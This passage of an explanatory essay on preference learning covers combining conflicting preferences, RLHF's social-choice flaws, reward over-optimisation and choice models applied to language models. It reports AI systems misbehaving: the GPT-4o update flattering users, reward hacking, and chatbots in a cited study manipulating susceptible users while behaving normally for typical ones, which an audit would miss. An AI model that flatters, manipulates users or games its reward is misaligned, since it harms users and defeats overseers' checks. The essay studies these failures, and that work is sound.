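Random choice can also go wrong over several steps. Suppose the assistant holds a train ticket with a 10-euro discount. It swaps this for a flight, which the traveller doesn't rank below the discounted ticket. It then swaps the flight for a full-price ticket for the same train, which she doesn't rank below the flight. She ends up on the same train but has lost 10 euros. Some philosophers conclude that rational preferences must be complete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply, drawing on work by Thornley and by Petersen, that the assistant only has to refuse any option she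 likes less than one it has already turned down. It would then keep the flight, because she likes the full-price ticket less than the discounted one it gave up.

The rule prevents the loss, but the assistant has to remember what it gave up. Two assistants with the same flight ticket and preferences may therefore respond differently to the same offer because of their histories. Defenders of complete preferences think the past shouldn't matter. This dependence on history seems a minor drawback for a booking assistant. Incomplete preferences are a bigger problem for a developer in training, because the usual methods need a single number to increase, and a partial ranking doesn't supply one.

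In return, the system doesn't push people towards a ranking they haven't formed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry about an AI system steering someone into a career because it is programmed to rate that career highest, when she hasn't yet worked out which life she prefers.

### Combining partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, who helped to prove that behaviour alone can't determine preferences, has proposed a way to build one set of preferences out of conflicting pieces. In the discussion under the blog post *Figuring out what Alice wants*, he starts by observing that people imagine situations and label some of the possible actions or outcomes as better or worse. He calls an imagined situation and its label a proto-preference. A meta-preference has the same form but concerns a person's own preferences, as when the traveller imagines caring less about speed and labels that as better.

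The method first finds these pieces, then combines them in a way that respects the meta-preferences. Armstrong would rather give a piece a very low weight than discard it, even if the meta-preferences would overrule it, because he fears where a habit of deleting desires might lead.

We can try this on the traveller's two states if we assume that the random part of her choices is equally large in both. Her late-night gap is 2.20 in favour of the flight and her planning gap is 0.85 in favour of the train, so the flight wins with equal weights. Suppose she wishes that her late-night urges counted for less, and we cut their weight to a tenth. The late-night gap then contributes only 0.22, and the train wins, as it does at any weight below about 0.39. The method needs a specific weight, but her meta-preference is only that the urges should count for less, which could mean half or a tenth.

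One commenter objected that proto-preferences are as hard to identify as preferences, since the same impossibility result applies to them. Armstrong replied that the result concerns behaviour, while his method uses the internal process that produces it. Two programs can behave identically and still label outcomes differently in their internal models. The commenter accepted that this was more specific but doubted that neuroscience could soon find the labels in a real brain. Even with a perfect scan, someone would have to decide which labels belong to the person. When the traveller imagines how her brother feels about flying, her brain contains a model of his likes and dislikes, which aren't hers. The commenter was still more optimistic about this approach to learning values than about any other.

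### Which desire should win

Except for the methods that leave gaps, each of these approaches has a rule for settling the conflict. A random-noise model favours whatever the person chooses most often. Muehlhauser and Helm favour the planning system, and Kleinberg and colleagues favour System 2. Users of Gul and Pesendorfer's model usually judge the outcome by the preferences she had when she chose the menu. Armstrong gives a lot of weight to meta-preferences.

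The noise rule is the hardest to defend here, since her most frequent choice depends on how often she books late. Following the planner is more plausible, because plans take more of a person's life into account. But planners make mistakes too. Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan (2006), in *Repenting Hyperopia*, found that people regret choosing work over pleasure more as time passes. Someone who plans every weekend around work and is "tempted" to see her friends may be better off giving in, in which case an app that helped her resist would enforce the worse of her two desires.

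Second-order desires seem to have more authority because they are judgments about the conflict. Frankfurt contrasts an addict who hates his craving with one who is content with it, and it seems right to say that the first addict's craving isn't what he really wants. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about desires is still only a desire, and that its higher level doesn't explain why it should take priority. A second-order desire can also come from a bad source. For example, a gay man raised in a hostile community may wish that he didn't desire men. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and is ashamed of the sympathy that stops him. Most readers think that he was right to follow his sympathy rather than his belief.

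I doubt that any one part of a person should always take priority. Huck's shame might disappear if he knew more and thought more clearly, but then the authority would come from the improved thinking, and we would again have to predict a reflective preference that nobody can observe.

Agreement between different kinds of evidence is a better guide. Suppose the traveller prefers the train when she plans, regrets her late-night flights the next morning, and still regrets them months later, when she has forgotten how tired she was. Her assistant could then offer to hold late-night bookings until breakfast, while letting her skip the delay. If she keeps the delay on for half a year and rarely skips it, that supports treating the late flights as temptation. If she skips it most nights and isn't sorry in the morning, her desire to take the train probably deserved less weight.

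## Combining the preferences of different people

Even if every traveller resolved her own inner conflicts, different travellers would still want different things. A booking assistant can buy each of them a different ticket. But a developer who trains one chatbot for millions of people usually fits one reward model to all the raters' comparisons. The model's scores then determine how the raters' disagreements are resolved, even if nobody has thought about how they should be.

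### How far people differ about AI

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyses 1,500 answers from the survey behind PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings mentioned earlier. Participants from 75 countries wrote a few sentences telling an AI model how to behave. The table shows how many asked for certain behaviours and how many asked for the opposite.

| Wish | Asked for it | Asked for the opposite |
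|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 |
| Friendly, caring help | 348 | 6 |
| Politeness | 331 | 4 |
| Adapting to the user or situation | 183 | 17 |
| A human-like manner | 131 | 76 |
| Guardrails on content | 106 | 38 |
| Trying to influence users' opinions | 12 | 265 |

Truthfulness was the only wish that more than a quarter of respondents mentioned, and they meant different things by it. Some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted every side of a question, and some wanted unpopular claims that they thought others were suppressing. Many wishes were also conditional, such as that the AI never sound human unless the user asks. A rater who can only pick one of two answers cannot express such a condition.

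The numbers are rough. All the participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, few came from the Global South, and two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately. The answers averaged 40 words, so people who didn't mention a subject may still care about it. Only 30 people asked for privacy, for example, but presumably many more want it. The splits over human-like manners and guardrails are harder to dismiss, because people on both sides raised these subjects without being asked about them.

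### What one reward model does with disagreement

Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B, and each always picks the one they prefer. Sixty prefer A by 1 unit of utility, and 40 prefer B by 10. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry model scores A higher than B by log(60/40), or about 0.41. But B's average utility is higher than A's by (40 × 10 − 60 × 1) / 100 = 3.4 units.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) give the hypothetical example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, which slightly improves the answers for most users but badly harms the few who need the money. The paper calls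 income a form of hidden context because it affects users' choices but doesn't appear in the training data.

With more than two options, the model's ranking follows a voting rule called the Borda count. In an election, each voter gives an option one point for every option she ranks below it. For comparison data with *m* options, the equivalent is

BC(*a*) = (1/*m*) Σ_*b* P(*a* beats *b*)

where an option beats itself with probability one half. This is the chance that *a* wins when a random person compares it with a random option. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks options in exactly this order under three conditions: every pair is equally likely to come up, the data are unlimited, and the model can give each option any score. Real reward models meet these conditions only approximately.

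The Borda winner can be an option that most people like less than another. Suppose 100 people have these rankings:

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A | B | C |
| 30 | B | C | A |
| 10 | C | B | A |

B gets 130 points, A gets 120 and C gets 50, so B wins, even though 60 people like A best. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that RLHF inherits from the Borda count. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' version of the example, A also has more than twice B's average utility.

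A developer can notice this failure if many people judge the same pairs. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these rankings predicts that B beats A 54% of the time, but B wins only 40%. No single set of scores can reproduce all three results.

Raters can also exploit the rule. If the 60 people who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, B's total would fall to 70 and A would win. Raters who understand how the model combines answers therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

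### Comparing one person's gain with another's loss

In the first example, we got the figure of 3.4 by assuming that a unit of utility means the same for all 100 people. We can't establish this from their choices, because each person's scale is arbitrary. We can divide the utilities of the 40 people who prefer B by ten without changing any of their rankings, even between gambles. Average utility is then 0.2 higher for A.

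Random errors do not reliably provide a common unit for comparing different people's preferences. If everyone's choices follow the logit formula with the same amount of noise, the 60 people who prefer A by 1 unit pick it only 73% of the time, while the other 40, who prefer B by 10 units, almost never pick A. A then wins 44% of all comparisons, and the reward model correctly favours B. But if the 60 people preferred A by 2 units, A would win 53% of comparisons, although average utility would still favour B by 2.8 units. This happens because the logistic curve flattens out, so someone who prefers B by 10 units picks it hardly more often than someone who prefers it by 5. Treating consistent choices as a sign of strong preferences also gives decisive people more weight than hesitant people who care just as much.

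When people choose without error, even unlimited comparisons may not show which option is better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two imaginary populations. In the first, half the people value B at 3 units more than A and half at 1 unit less, so B is better by 1 on average. In the second, half value B at 1 unit more and half at 3 units less, so B is worse by 1. Half the people choose B in both populations, so comparisons can't distinguish them. The learned ranking matches average utility if people's differences from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every option. That may be roughly true of minor differences in taste, but it is false of the grants, which matter far more to one group than to the other.

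Other ways of choosing a common unit also have problems. If we measure utility by what people would pay, rich people count for more. If we rescale everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1, a person who barely cares counts as much as one whose education depends on the result. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) describes how the economist John Harsanyi derived a weighted sum of individual utilities from assumptions about rationality, but choosing the weights still requires comparing people's utilities.

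I think we can still say confidently that the low-income students have more at stake. We know what college costs and how much a degree can change someone's life, and most of us think this should count. But that judgement combines facts and moral views that don't come from the comparisons, and a developer who relies on it should say so.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. The rule must work for any set of individual rankings, and the group ranking must be complete and transitive. Arrow proved that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

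- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the group's ranking.

The second condition is also called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it differs from the logit property of that name, which concerns the odds of choosing each option.

A reward model gives every answer a number, so its ranking is complete and transitive. Any method that builds one from raters' rankings alone must therefore break one of the three conditions for some possible group of raters. Standard preference learning breaks the second. In the three-option example, B ranks above A, but removing C would make A win by 60 to 40, even though no rater has changed her mind about A or B. Adding a near-copy of C would increase B's lead from 10 points to 40, so the order of two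 good answers can depend on how many similar bad ones the developer collected. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites earlier work that makes the ranking robust to near-copies by reweighting the comparisons.

Following the majority on each pair would satisfy all three conditions, but the result may not be a ranking. Suppose one person ranks A over B over C, another B over C over A, and a third C over A over B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can represent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that cycles of this kind are the only obstacle to representing the group's preferences with a reward model.

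Developers can avoid a dictator by giving up the second condition. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023), which applies the theorem to RLHF, reaches dictatorship only for rules that keep that condition. Arrow also assumed that a rule uses only rankings. *Welfarist Control Design* notes that, as Amartya Sen showed, the limits change once we allow some comparisons of welfare between people. And the theorem doesn't apply if each user can have a different chatbot, because nobody needs a group ranking. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, add that elections have fixed voters and candidates, while a reward model must score prompts and answers that no rater has seen. Results about voting therefore need adjusting before we apply them to RLHF.

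### Overruling a unanimous preference

The Borda count respects unanimous preferences when the model can give every option its own score. But a reward model has to score new answers, so it calculates scores from features. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove that when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, Bradley–Terry fitting and a wide class of similar methods can rank one answer above another even though everyone prefers the second. This can happen even with complete rankings from every rater.

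We can illustrate their proof with two features, detail and warmth. The majority likes detail but likes warmth much more, while the minority dislikes detail and doesn't care about warmth. Raters compare three answers. Two are equally warm, but one has twice as much detail as the other, and the third has neither quality. The majority ranks them from most to least detailed, and the minority ranks them in reverse. The model that best fits these comparisons gives detail a positive weight and warmth zero weight.

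If we add an answer almost identical to the third but slightly warmer and slightly less detailed, everyone prefers it to the third, the majority for its warmth and the minority for its lack of detail. The model still scores it lower, because correcting such a small difference would make the model fit the other comparisons worse.

The same example also violates pairwise majority consistency, another condition that Ge and colleagues consider. This condition requires the model to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the model can produce it. They propose a voting rule that meets both conditions. It counts how many rivals each answer beats by majority vote, then fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the highest-scoring answer that some set of weights can put there. It never places an answer above one that everyone prefers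 to it. To use the rule, a developer must know which answer the majority prefers in every pair and which preferences are unanimous, but ordinary RLHF data may be too sparse to show either.

Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. Their example shows that the failure can happen, but not how often it does in a large neural network that learns its own features. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports an algorithm that, on artificial and real preference data, violates the two conditions less often than Bradley–Terry fitting does.

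### How much average utility can be lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how far training can fall short of the highest possible average utility. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. They assume that everyone has utilities between 0 and 1 and the same rationality parameter *β*.

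Suppose *β* is 5, so that someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time. About 9% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The rest value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.04. Every comparison then splits evenly, because a few people's near-certain choices balance many people's slight preference the other way. The special answer has an average utility of 0.092 and the others 0.036, but if each person makes only one comparison, nobody can tell from the data which answer is special.

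From examples like this, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(*β*/2) × (1 + exp(−*β*)) / (1 − exp(−*β*))

when each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers. At *β* = 5 this is 2.5, so even the best method can guarantee only 39% of the highest possible average. The guarantee for RLHF is lower, though at least 16%, if nothing holds the chatbot close to the original model.

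The usual penalty for moving away from that model can make the distortion of RLHF much worse, and it may then grow exponentially with *β*. The reward model fits the pairs that raters see often at the expense of rare ones. If the penalty effectively limits the chatbot to two answers that raters seldom compared with each other, the chatbot may pick the much worse one.

Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, achieves the best possible guarantee with or without the penalty. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix beats in more than half of comparisons. In the majority-cycle example, it would produce A, B and C equally often. But in the original 60–40 case, it would still always choose A if people chose without error. Its guarantee covers only the average over everyone, so it doesn't protect any particular group. The guarantee also depends on a common scale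 from 0 to 1, which is itself a way of comparing people.

### Alternatives to a single average

A developer can estimate each group's preferences separately with a mixed model like the mixed logit. But Gölz and colleagues point out that if raters are anonymous and each makes only one comparison, the developer cannot sort them into groups. Even with good estimates, the developer still has to decide what a shared chatbot should do.

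Siththaranjan and colleagues predict a range of scores for each answer instead of sorting raters. A wide range suggests that people disagree about the answer or are applying different standards. They tested this on a dataset that mixed judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. On "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. One of the new models did so 13% of the time when the researchers ranked answers by the bottom of their range, and it was only two percentage points less accurate than the ordinary model at judging helpfulness. Ranking answers this way suits harmful requests, but it could also remove the information about grants, because an answer's score would depend on the people who like it least.

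Personalisation avoids the need for agreement on matters that affect only the user, such as how friendly a chatbot sounds. In the PRISM answers, 12% of people asked for some kind of adaptation and 1% rejected it, although the question invited them to mention different contexts. A personalised system has to learn more about its users, which reduces their privacy, and it may just tell them what they already believe. Personalisation can't settle disputes over guardrails, because giving a user instructions for a weapon, for example, affects other people too. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale mention a proposal for personalisation within bounds, but people would still have to agree on the bounds.

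An explicit voting rule at least makes it clear how disagreements are settled. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a developer could train a model to predict what share of people prefer one answer to another, then apply the Borda count or a majority-based rule to its predictions. The developer could change the rule later without collecting new data, but some rules, such as counting first choices, need fuller rankings. Every rule also violates at least one of Arrow's conditions, and people may still vote strategically.

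The last option is to favour answers that every group accepts. Community Notes on X works somewhat like this, since it shows a note on a post only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This protects minorities from being outvoted, but someone has to decide which groups count, and each group gains a veto. In the 60–40 case, each group may veto the other's preferred answer. A rule that minimises the largest loss to any group would choose B, but it requires comparing a loss of 10 units for one group with a loss of 1 for the other. People who can't agree on answers may still agree on rules for the system, which is a different approach from combining their preferences.

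## Letting an AI system act on the estimates

Suppose the traveller's assistant stops predicting which ticket she will buy and starts buying tickets for her. It scores every journey on sale with her three weights and books the one with the highest score. It finds three connecting night coaches that cost 10 euros in total, take eight and a half hours and emit 15 kilograms of carbon dioxide. The coaches score −4.5 and the flight −4.8, so the assistant books the coaches. She would hate the journey, but the model has no weight for changing coaches at two in the morning, because she has never done it.

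The same weights might forecast her bookings well for years, because a forecaster applies them to options like those in the data, where comfort varies little and leaving it out of the model does little harm. An assistant that maximises the score searches everything on sale, including journeys unlike any she has taken. A journey can then rank first because it is good or because the model overrates it.

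### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose the true values of the 100 journeys follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model's errors are independent of them and have the same distribution. Each estimate is the sum of a value and an error, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest estimate should average about 2.5 × 1.41, or 3.5. Values and errors have the same spread, so on average each accounts for half of a high estimate, and the expected true value of the journey the assistant picks is only about 1.8. The model's estimates are right on average across all 100 journeys, but its estimate for the chosen journey is too high on average.

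This alone is no reason to stop searching, because the true value of the chosen journey still rises as the assistant considers more journeys. But that value can fall if the errors have heavier tails, meaning that huge mistakes are rare but much more common than a normal distribution implies. Suppose that for one journey in a thousand the errors are spread 100 times as widely, perhaps because the journey has a feature that was absent from the model's data.

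| Journeys searched | Estimate of the pick, normal errors | True value, normal errors | True value, with rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | about 0 |

Among 10,000 journeys, about ten have the wider errors, and one of those ten nearly always ranks first. Its true value is no better than that of a journey picked at random. An analyst who checked the model on 300 journeys would probably find none of these errors and conclude that it worked well.

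### Attributes that nobody mentioned

The assistant's score leaves out comfort altogether. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study how much harm such an omission can do. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and an AI system receives a score that depends on only some of them. More of any attribute is better for her, but they all draw on limited resources. The system raises its score step by step, as far as it can.

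If the system settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the system could lower that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned one.

Their main theorem needs two further conditions. The first is, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or bad, which tends to hold when each attribute has diminishing returns. The second is that some unmentioned attribute can fall very low. If both hold, the system eventually pushes her utility below any given level, whichever attributes she left out and however the system searches.

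Their example is a platform whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four. None can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers reward the system only for revenue and engagement quality. Suppose these two start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. The system can first raise the total to 20, when all four attributes stand at 5. These early gains would encourage the designers to let it continue, but if it continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, the total falls to 14.1.

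This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about resources. On a real platform, miserable users may leave and reduce revenue, so a system rewarded for revenue would have some incentive to protect their well-being. The attributes most at risk are those that never affect the score, even indirectly.

### Reward models pushed too far

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in chatbot training in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, fitted other reward models to its judgements, and optimised a language model's answers against those fitted models. The gold score rose at first, then fell while the fitted model's score kept rising. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term over-optimisation for the phase in which raising the measured reward lowers the true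 one.

For models trained by reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and *a* and *b* depend on the size of the fitted reward model and its dataset. The curve peaks at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1) and returns to its starting level at *d* = exp(*a*/*b*). A chatbot has therefore lost everything it gained from training when its KL divergence reaches 7.4 times the value at the peak. A developer who watches only the fitted score will not see this loss.

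Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fitted methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. Smaller models, and models kept closer to the original, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting the training objective for length did not prevent over-optimisation. Both experiments used a model as the final judge, so the peak might be elsewhere for human judges. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* points out that the 2022 experiments found no clean rule for the effect of preference dataset size, so it is also hard to predict how more data would move the peak.

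A small mistake in the reward can stop an AI system from doing what the person wants. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses rewards that give some credit for a means as well as for the end it serves. Suppose the traveller's assistant can spend her loyalty points on a free holiday worth 100 units, and then needs 100 days to rebuild the balance. If the reward also gives it 5 units for each day it holds a full balance, the assistant never books the holiday, because hoarding earns 5 units a day and spending earns about 1 on average.

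The factor exp(*r*/*β*) in the RLHF formula also magnifies errors in the reward *r*, and more so when the penalty *β* is small. If the reward model overrates an answer by 1 unit, that answer's probability relative to the others is multiplied by about 7 when *β* is 0.5, and by about 55 when *β* is 0.25. Gans (2026) proves a general result of this kind in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, showing that RLHF can amplify the harm from a misaligned reward.

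### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated chatbot flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains what went wrong.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that users sometimes rate more agreeable answers higher. OpenAI also had evidence that the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases.

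Automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks and went ahead with the release. It later wrote that this had been the wrong decision. OpenAI did not publish a controlled comparison, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change came from the ratings. Still, a thumbs-up records how a user feels just after reading an answer, not whether the advice served her well a week later.

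Recent experiments suggest that this omission matters. Myra Cheng and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, including one in which people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. A flattering AI left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

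In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) had people discuss political topics with chatbots. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, and people tended to see that chatbot as unbiased. Both teams measured the effects soon after brief exchanges, so they can't show how long they last. But a developer who chose between the chatbots in the first study by user ratings would have picked the one that made people less willing to make amends.

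### Changing the person instead of the journey

An assistant can also raise its score by changing what the traveller wants. If it persuades her to stop caring about carbon, the flight's utility rises from −4.8 to −4.2, as much as it would with a 30-euro discount, even though her journey is the same.

Whether this counts as success depends on whether we use her old preferences or her new ones. The assistant gains by persuading her if we use the new ones. It gains nothing if we use the old ones, but then it must also ignore any later change of mind, including one she reaches by reading about the climate on her own. We could forbid the assistant to influence her at all, but almost any recommendation has some influence.

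In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) show that training methods which treat preferences as fixed can implicitly reward a system for influencing them. They compare eight ways of defining the goal when preferences change, and find that each either permits influence that people wouldn't want or makes the system too cautious. They conclude that there may be no straightforward solution.

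A system can learn to manipulate people without being programmed to do so. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users. Some chatbots learned manipulative tactics because these earned better feedback. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the chatbots learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. An audit based on typical users would probably miss the manipulation.

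### Safeguards and what they need

An assistant that stays uncertain about the traveller's utilities can correct for the selection effect. If true values and estimation errors are normally distributed around 0, with standard deviations of 1 and *s*, the assistant should multiply each estimate by 1/(1 + *s*²). Suppose a familiar train has an estimate of 2 and an *s* of 0.5, while an unusual route has an estimate of 3.5 and an *s* of 2. The corrected values are 1.6 and 0.7, so the assistant should book the train. The correction works only if the assistant knows that its estimate for the unusual route is less reliable. If it uses an *s* of 0.5 for both, it still wrongly books the unusual route.

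Uncertainty also gives the assistant a reason to ask before doing something unusual. The night coaches score 0.3 units higher than the flight on the known weights, but suppose the assistant thinks there is a 20% chance that she would find them 5 units worse. A correct answer is worth 12 euros to her, by the same calculation as for the assistant's earlier questions. For asking to work, the assistant must be able to recognise unusual actions, and ask rarely enough that she reads each request. She must also be able to judge the proposal from its description, but an assistant trained on her approvals could learn to write flattering descriptions, such as calling the coaches an adventure.

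Another safeguard keeps the system close to behaviour that people already know. If a chatbot writes 100 answers and sends the one with the highest reward, any kind of answer becomes at most 100 times as likely as before. A disaster that would have occurred once in a million answers now occurs at most once in 10,000. But this protects users only if the original behaviour is safe enough, and it limits how much the system can improve.

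The KL penalty is a weaker limit because it restricts only the average departure. Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if errors in the reward have heavy enough tails, a system can get a very high average reward with a tiny KL divergence and be no more useful than before. It can do this by giving slightly more probability to answers with extremely inflated scores.

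Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies for attributes omitted from the score. The first is for the system to leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that a properly chosen score can rise only when the person's utility rises too. This is hard to arrange, since someone has to protect attributes that nobody has listed. The second is for the person to keep revising the score so that it always covers what matters most to her at the time. This guarantees improvement only if the system changes the world slowly compared with how often she revises the score, wastes nothing, and never interferes with her revisions. If the system might be wasteful, the only choice that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

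Gans recommends training a system to predict and applying preferences afterwards. Suppose the assistant can buy a flexible ticket for 10 euros, and missing the connection without one would cost the traveller 100 euros. It should buy the flexible ticket whenever the chance of missing the connection is at least 10 / 100, or 10%. If her costs change, only this threshold has to change. A system trained only to decide whether to buy may never have learned to distinguish a 5% risk from an 8% one. But Gans also shows that building preferences into the system can be better when people find probabilities too laborious to use.

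The most dependable safeguard may be to keep the task narrow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that reward learning suits only narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other. An assistant that can choose only among direct trains and flights under 200 euros cannot choose the night coaches. The designer must enforce these limits outside the learned score, though, because if a limit is only a penalty within the score, the optimiser can break it whenever other gains outweigh the penalty.

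### Choice models applied to AI systems

Even with the best safeguards, the traveller's instructions will leave some trade-offs open, and the assistant will settle them according to its own tendencies. Researchers use choice models to measure those tendencies.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of events, presenting each pair in both orders, and fitted Thurstone's model to the answers. More capable models gave more coherent answers. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. Simple formulas applied to the models' internal activity could also predict the fitted utilities.

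Some of the implied trade-offs were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve *a* ln *N* + *b* to the utility of saving *N* lives in each country, then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, one life in Japan had the same utility as roughly ten in the United States.

That figure depends heavily on how much the model's choices change with the number of lives. Suppose two countries have the same *a* and their values of *b* differ by 0.23. If *a* is 1, the exchange rate is 1.26 to 1. If *a* is 0.1, because the model's choices hardly differ between 10 lives and 100, the rate is 10 to 1. A slight preference for one country's name can therefore look like a willingness to sacrifice nine extra people. The surveys about migrating birds had the same weakness.

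Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, studied a simpler trade-off more closely. Twelve models chose between two investments, each described by its expected return *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and answered with a single letter. A language model picks its next word or letter by applying the logit formula to internal scores. For the seven models with published weights, Buchanan and Foster could read those scores directly instead of estimating them from choices. For the other five, they mostly relied on repeated answers.

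They described each model's risk attitude with the utility *μ* − *β*(*σ*² + *μ*²), where *β* measures risk aversion and is unrelated to the other uses of that letter here. All twelve models were risk averse, with *β* between about 0.003 and 0.011. The fitted utilities of the least cautious models favour an investment with a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 35% over one with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, while those of the most cautious models favour the reverse.

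Buchanan and Foster also tested whether the choices were consistent. The table shows five of the models, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Model | Rankings free of cycles | Identical options treated equally | Odds unaffected by a worse third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
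| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

All twelve models favoured an investment with a higher return and less risk over one that was worse in both respects. But most strongly favoured one position when the two options were identical, and adding an inferior third option changed the odds between the first two. A score of 0.5 in the last column corresponds to a threefold change. Buchanan and Foster note that position has no economic consequence when the options are identical. When the options differ, it does have a consequence, and among the models with published weights, position alone decided 14% of genuine trade-offs and 42% of choices between options of nearly equal utility.

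Both studies averaged over the two option orders. This removes order bias from the estimates but can hide it, because a model that always picks the first option will look indifferent between the two.

### Objections to calling these values

Fitted utilities describe answers to one kind of question, and those answers can depend on the wording. When Buchanan and Foster presented the same investments in a compact table, Llama 3.1 (8B) became almost risk neutral, with *β* falling from 0.009 to 0.0002. This change was much larger than the fourfold difference between models, although most other models moved far less. Asking models to reason before answering did not reliably help, and in three of the four models tested it greatly increased the bias towards the first option. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) cites several studies in which a persona or examples in the prompt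 substantially changed the preferences a model expressed.

The answers may also fail to predict what a system does. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities carry over to other formats, but naming a painting is still a hypothetical choice. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven newer models and correctly predicted 94% of held-out choices, but still reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly compares fifteen choice tasks with behaviour in strategic interactions, and allows for some answers being random lapses.

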